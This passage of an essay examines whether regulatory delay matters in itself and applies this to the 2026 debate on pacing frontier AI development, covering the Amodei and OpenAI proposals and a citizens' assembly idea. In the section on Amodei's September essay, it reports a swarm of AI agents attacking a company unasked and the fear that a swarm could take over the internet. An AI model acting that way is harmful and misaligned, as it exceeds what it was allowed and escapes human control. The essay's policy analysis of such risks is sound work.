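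The example of the debt repaid late therefore doesn't prove that slow regulation is wrong in itself, because the borrower had made a promise and a parliament may not have made one. The example of the 240 workers who moved happily into equally good jobs doesn't prove that speed never matters in itself either, because nobody had promised them a slower transition. The result might be different if somebody had.

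Brown thinks the fault lies in how people add rather than in addition itself. In his terms, a pair of cases about a debt measures the value of being late if a payment is due, not the value of lateness alone. He also points out that some parts cannot exist by themselves. A bicycle pedal can lie on a shelf without a bicycle, but nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red. He thinks the value we give to parts like redness makes no practical difference, since we never meet them alone. Lateness seems to be like this, because nothing can be merely late. It has to be a late thing of some kind, such as a payment, warning or verdict, and we can judge each of these as a whole.

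Kagan's point is a bigger problem for the claim that timing matters only through outcomes than for the claim that it sometimes matters in itself. The first claim covers every case, so one sound counterexample would refute it, whereas the second could be true even if timing made no difference in a hundred other cases. To be sound, the counterexample must compare two cases that differ only in timing, and our reaction to them must be reliable.

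Norland and Sudland fail the first of these conditions because they differ in more than how long each government waited after learning of the danger. They also differ in whether officials ignored a report, knowingly exposed buyers to a risk, and withheld a warning. We could try to remove these differences one at a time. If Sudland's officials had published the report on the day it arrived, they would not have withheld a warning. If they had also had a good reason to wait before banning the material, they would not have neglected their duty. But few people would then think that Sudland had done anything wrong, because these changes remove what made its delay objectionable.

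It is better to compare several cases with different backgrounds. Suppose a council keeps an engineer's report on a bridge for a year, and the bridge turns out to be sound. If the council had promised residents that it would publish the report within a month and forgot, the residents have a complaint. If it made the same promise but a flood closed its offices for the year, they have little or no complaint. If it had never promised to publish and had no duty to, it is at most badly run. The delay is equally long in each case, so it must be wrong only when combined with a duty to publish and the lack of an excuse.

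### Norland and Sudland again

Someone who judges governments only by actual results must conclude that Sudland did nothing worse than Norland, although she can still want Sudland's careless officials replaced. Someone who judges by expected results can call Sudland's conduct gravely wrong and Norland's blameless, but she has trouble explaining why a buyer who stayed well has a grievance of her own.

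A rule consequentialist can say that Sudland broke a rule that everyone has reason to want governments to keep. If the rule gives each citizen a right to a prompt warning, the buyer has a grievance after all, even though the rule is justified by its results.

On the view that lateness can wrong someone, Sudland left people it had undertaken to protect without a warning for ten years, and so wronged them. On the constitutive view, the ten-year delay is part of what made the officials' treatment of the buyers wrong, since the buyers were entitled to decide for themselves whether to take the risk. Norland's buyers were just as ignorant, but their government was not keeping anything from them. On either view, the slowness is not an additional fault.

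Changing the story separates these views from the one based on expected results. Suppose that shops in Sudland had stopped selling the material before the report arrived, that none was left in use, and that the officials knew this. A ban could no longer protect anyone, so there was nothing wrong with delaying it for ten years. But the thousand sick people kept asking what had made them ill, and the report in the officials' drawer contained the answer. Suppose the officials also knew that the answer would bring as much distress as comfort and would not change what anybody did.

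If expected results are all that matter, the officials did nothing wrong by keeping the answer to themselves. Many people will think the officials owed the patients the answer in the first year. If that is right, the officials wronged the patients by answering late but not by imposing the ban late, although they were equally slow with both.

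## What do the arguments imply for the pace of AI development?

Officials who regulate AI write rules for systems that improve while drafts are still circulating, whereas Sudland's officials had ten years to deal with one report about a material that never changed. What to do about this depends partly on how far regulation lags behind AI development and partly on which arguments about timing are right.

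### The gap in numbers

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 1,198 days later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then works out the length at which a system succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for this length over the full series since 2019. Over 1,198 days, that means growth by a factor of

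2^(1,198 ÷ 196.5) ≈ 68

On this trend, the tasks AI systems can do became about 68 times longer while the EU made one law. That figure is calculated from a fitted trend and is sensitive to the doubling time. If each doubling had taken twice as long, the tasks would have become only about eight times longer. The figure also measures the length of tasks, not AI's effect on society. A system that can do much longer tasks may change little in a school that doesn't use it.

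The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in safety-critical fields. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The last of them will take effect more than seven years after the proposal. Postponing them can be reasonable if companies and regulators are not ready, so the dates alone don't prove that the EU is acting too late.

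Public deliberation faces the same gap. Ireland took nineteen months to get from the first meeting of its citizens' assembly to a referendum. If METR's trend continued, the length of tasks that AI systems can do would double three times in that period. If a process about AI took as long, voters would be deciding about systems quite unlike those the assembly first discussed.

*Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), a report from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative edited by its director, Andrew Maynard, examines frameworks under which innovators should anticipate effects, include the public, reflect on their own aims and respond to what they learn. It finds that these frameworks "were not built for speed, secrecy, or geopolitical rivalry", and concludes that they are still useful but not enough on their own.

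This is weak evidence about the real world. According to the title page, an OpenAI research tool prepared the text. The finding also assumes events like those in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. But one part of the reasoning is easy to check. Consultation takes months, so if capabilities jump every month, developers will have replaced the system by the time the public gives advice on it.

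Slower development would give people more time to respond, but it would not reduce secrecy. If a company hides what its models can do, people have no more to discuss after a year's delay than before it. In terms of the earlier inequality, slower development delays the date of entrenchment, but secrecy delays the date when people know enough.

### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable AI models. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the text. The signatories thought that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time".

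The letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI development deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and Fortune (2026) describes its language as careful and slightly vague.

Some executives soon went further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

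In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He said two developments had convinced him. AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a worldwide agreement.

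Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, backed Amodei too. He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

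Others opposed a slowdown or doubted it was needed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also cites China's Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

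Zuckerberg's example shows that one company can delay one model, but it doesn't address the July signatories' worry about what happens when competitors don't delay theirs.

Many people distrusted the companies' motives. Alberto mentions the theory that Amodei's essay was marketing for a stock market listing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a listing, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development. These facts are a reason not to let companies judge whether they have slowed down enough, but they don't show that Amodei is wrong, because a self-interested person can still give a good argument.

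### What has happened since October

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous stretch safely. He proposes a law with five parts. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model, as well as before releasing it.
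- Government bodies or licensed third parties would test models, and the authorities could block unacceptably dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would have almost the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

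Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said this wait could grow over time.

On the same day, OpenAI published an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises the essay's two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI surpasses people, which could rise as safety methods improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September,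 and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Critics think these plans are too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could turn into "safety-washing".

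Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, likes much of the essay but doubts Anthropic will act on it. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations.

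### Safety and the right to decide

Most of the reasons people gave in this dispute are instrumental, so they don't depend on speed mattering in itself. The July signatories wanted time to deal with risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Pachocki was worried about alignment, and Trump about who wins. Sanders compared AI developers to drivers racing towards a cliff.

Amodei's main argument is also instrumental. He says the question about slowing AI was always "what would you do with the extra time?" and that there was no good answer in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

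He also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would give people more time for public deliberation. This sounds like an appeal to a right to decide, though someone could favour deliberation only because it leads to better policy. He gives this reason far less space than safety.

Amodei's proposed waits are also much better suited to research than to public debate. Mynavi News explains that a waiting period gives human researchers time to study a new model, and ninety days may well be useful for that. But ninety days is less than a sixth of Ireland's nineteen months, and it would give the public little chance to take part unless the regulator extended the wait many times.

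In OpenAI's essay, Altman and Brockman say that even an AI system perfectly aligned with human values could end up beyond human control. Someone who cared only about outcomes might welcome such a system if it really did what was best for people. To object, she would have to doubt that anyone could verify the alignment, or count control over the future as part of a good outcome. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves can object without doing either.

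Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's essay calls for society to decide how far AI surpasses people. Yet OpenAI's plan relies on standards that AI companies agree among themselves, with no specific role for governments. Amodei would give the authority to the law. His plan fits better with the idea that the public has a right to decide, although OpenAI's essay states that idea more plainly.

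### Landemore and Tang's assembly

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want the public to have a much larger role. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

They begin by asking why companies that say they want to slow down keep going. They describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The race with China makes the American one harder to stop, because American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying that China would win.

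People often call such a race a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing, whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave first. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

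For example, suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another company races is worth 0. If a company has one rival, which will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average, so the company should slow down if *q* is above ¾.

Suppose a company will slow down only if the chance that its rivals all do the same is above ¾. If it has four rivals, any one of which can spoil the result by racing, and each independently slows down with probability *q*, then *q*⁴ must be above ¾, so *q* must be above about 93%. Companies that all prefer a shared slowdown may therefore race because they are a little unsure of one another.

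If racing while everyone else slows down were worth 5, a company would race even if it were certain that the others would not, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because an unsafe race might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that "whoever wins AI wins", will reject this assumption. Reassurance that others will slow down would not persuade such a person to do the same unless they also changed their mind about the risk or faced a penalty for racing.

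If Landemore and Tang are right about the game, the participants need assurance rather than a world government. They say assurance requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would help with verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. The assembly is supposed to be more credible because it would belong to neither side.

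OpenAI's proposed measure has a similar weakness. The company wants to define thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI notes that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

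A world assembly would struggle to gain authority, since neither the US nor the Chinese government would have to obey it. Even though France's president had promised to back the country's climate convention, the government weakened or left out many of its proposals. At most, an assembly on AI could embarrass governments that ignored its public judgement, which might matter more to an elected government than to an unelected one.

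An assembly on AI would also need to work quickly or continuously. Ireland's assembly took eight and a half months to report on one subject. A report that named a safe level of AI capability could be out of date by the time it was published. Members could reduce this risk by setting conditions, such as what evidence a company must publish before it trains a larger model, and by meeting again at fixed intervals.

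Giving the assembly power over the pace of AI development could also weaken its role as a witness, since people trust a witness partly because she has no power over the result. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to influence its members. Ordinary citizens would also depend on experts to tell them whether a company had kept its word, so all sides would need to find those experts credible too.

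The stag-hunt argument supports the assembly only as a means of reassuring everyone, so it would support using a small team of inspectors instead if they could do that equally well. Inspectors would not be enough for someone who thinks people have a claim to take part in such decisions. An assembly chosen by lot would be better than a decision by a few companies, but the billions of people not chosen would still need some way to take part.

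### Matching arguments to remedies

People who complain about the pace of AI may want institutions to act faster, companies to slow down, or companies to advance only when they have adequate safeguards. The arguments about timing support different remedies, and each leaves some room for alternatives.

| Argument | Remedy it most directly supports | What else might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials must protect people from dangers they know about | Faster institutions | Voluntary standards, if companies keep them |
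| People cannot adjust as fast as their work changes | Slower spread | Retraining and help with income |
| People may be unable to correct some mistakes | Advance conditional on safeguards | Systems that are easy to withdraw |
| People have a claim to deliberate before entrenchment | Slower development | Earlier disclosure or quicker deliberation |
| Sick people are waiting for the benefits | No delay without a good reason | Exemptions for medical uses |

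In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. A government can respond faster without rushing its parliament. Under Amodei's proposed testing law, legislators would debate once about what powers a regulator should have, and the regulator could later block a dangerous model in days. But this arrangement leaves particular decisions to a few officials, so it does more for safety than for public participation.

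Making AI development conditional on safeguards does not set a fixed pace. If developers can show within a week that a model is safe, the delay is a week, and if they never can, the condition works as a ban. The condition fits timeliness better than a general slowdown does, and it agrees with Bostrom's finding that the best launch date depends on how safety tests turn out. It also partly answers Sunstein's worry about precaution, because developers can end the delay by producing evidence.

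The weakness of delaying AI development until safeguards are adequate is that somebody has to judge when they are. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, developers will meet the conditions for proceeding without making their models safe enough. A longer delay would then be safer, if scientists used the time to develop better tests.

Even perfect tests would not ensure public deliberation, because a harmless model would pass them at once, however little the public had discussed it. A law could also require parliament to approve certain uses, such as AI judges. That would delay those uses without holding back AI research.

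People who disagree about whether timing matters in itself can still agree on several measures. Publishing risk assessments and reports of serious incidents helps researchers prevent accidents and lets citizens learn earlier what they need to discuss. Independent evaluators serve both purposes if they are allowed to report to the public.

Both sides also have reason to support the July letter and Pope Leo XIV's call for a politics able to slow things down. An outcome theorist can value the ability to slow AI as an option, even if she hopes nobody will use it. Someone who thinks people have a right to decide will want that ability so that a vote for delay can take effect.

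### A slowdown that makes nothing safer

The two views have different implications when a slowdown would not improve safety. Suppose a company finishes a model that would take over most tutoring and office work within a year of its release, and every competent evaluator agrees that delaying the release by nineteen months would not make it safer. The country could use those months to hold an assembly and a referendum.

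An outcome theorist may still favour waiting, because schools could prepare, parliament could decide how to help people who lose their jobs, and voters might obey the resulting rules more willingly. To test whether deliberation matters in itself, we have to suppose that it brings none of these benefits and that voters would approve the release anyway. The outcome theorist should then want the company to release the model at once, because delay would only keep people from using it.

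If people have a claim to take part in decisions that reshape their lives, the company still has a reason to wait. By going ahead, it would make the choice for everyone, even if it correctly predicted how they would vote. Tools that help people deliberate could shorten the nineteen months.

This reason is weaker the more people lose by waiting. If the model would mostly save office workers some time, nineteen months seems a reasonable delay for a decision that may be hard to reverse. If it would save many thousands of lives, that should probably outweigh the claim to deliberate, at least for medical uses. The company could release the model to hospitals first, unless that would entrench it everywhere else.

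If people have a right to decide, a delay must also include a public process that gives them a real chance to do so. Otherwise the same company still makes the decision, only later. Anthropic's six-week postponement may make its next model safer, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide whether to extend it, and nobody outside the company has gained a vote. On the instrumental view, this doesn't matter if the extra security work succeeds.

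The pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 comes fairly close to this test. If Amodei is right that it would have taught researchers little, his safety argument gave no reason for it. A claim to deliberate could have supported it, since people might have used the time to discuss what they wanted from AI. But the pause might have been too early for that as well, because people would have known little about the coming systems and might have had to repeat much of the discussion in 2026.

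The two views also differ on Musk's suggestion that companies could continue their research but withhold the results. Withholding them would help with the claim to deliberate about tutoring and office work, since a model cannot become entrenched there before anyone can use it. But a company could still use the model internally to build a stronger one, so the danger that worries Amodei most would remain, and the public would know less about it.

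### If others keep going

The usual objection to slowing down is that somebody else will set the pace instead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no company can risk slowing down alone. If a careful company loses its lead to a careless one, the world may become less safe. Amodei applies a version of this argument to countries when he says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

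The objection limits how long one side can slow down alone, but it doesn't rule out every slowdown. A company that is six months ahead can wait three months and still be ahead, if its rivals don't speed up in response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. If they overestimate this advantage, even a short delay could be a serious error, so the case for waiting depends on good information about rivals.

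The objection applies to deliberation too, since a country that debates for nineteen months does not delay developers elsewhere. Its citizens might do better to spend some of that time seeking an agreement with other countries, though they can still decide whether their own courts and schools use the technology.

If only outcomes matter, a company's slowdown is pointless when it changes nothing because a rival releases the same technology on the same day. This conclusion is less obvious if people can be wronged without being made worse off. It was wrong for Franz to torture a man even though Hans would otherwise have tortured him. Similarly, a company that gives people no say in a technology that will reshape their lives cannot excuse itself just by pointing out that its competitor would not have asked them either.

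But the comparison with Franz is limited, because a company that stopped would not give people the say they are owed. The reply also cannot justify a slowdown that puts a more dangerous developer in charge, since people have a claim to be protected as well as consulted. The company can do more for both claims by supporting a law that also binds its competitors. Bullock doubts that Anthropic will do this, and wants someone to write the strong bill that Amodei describes so that the company has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
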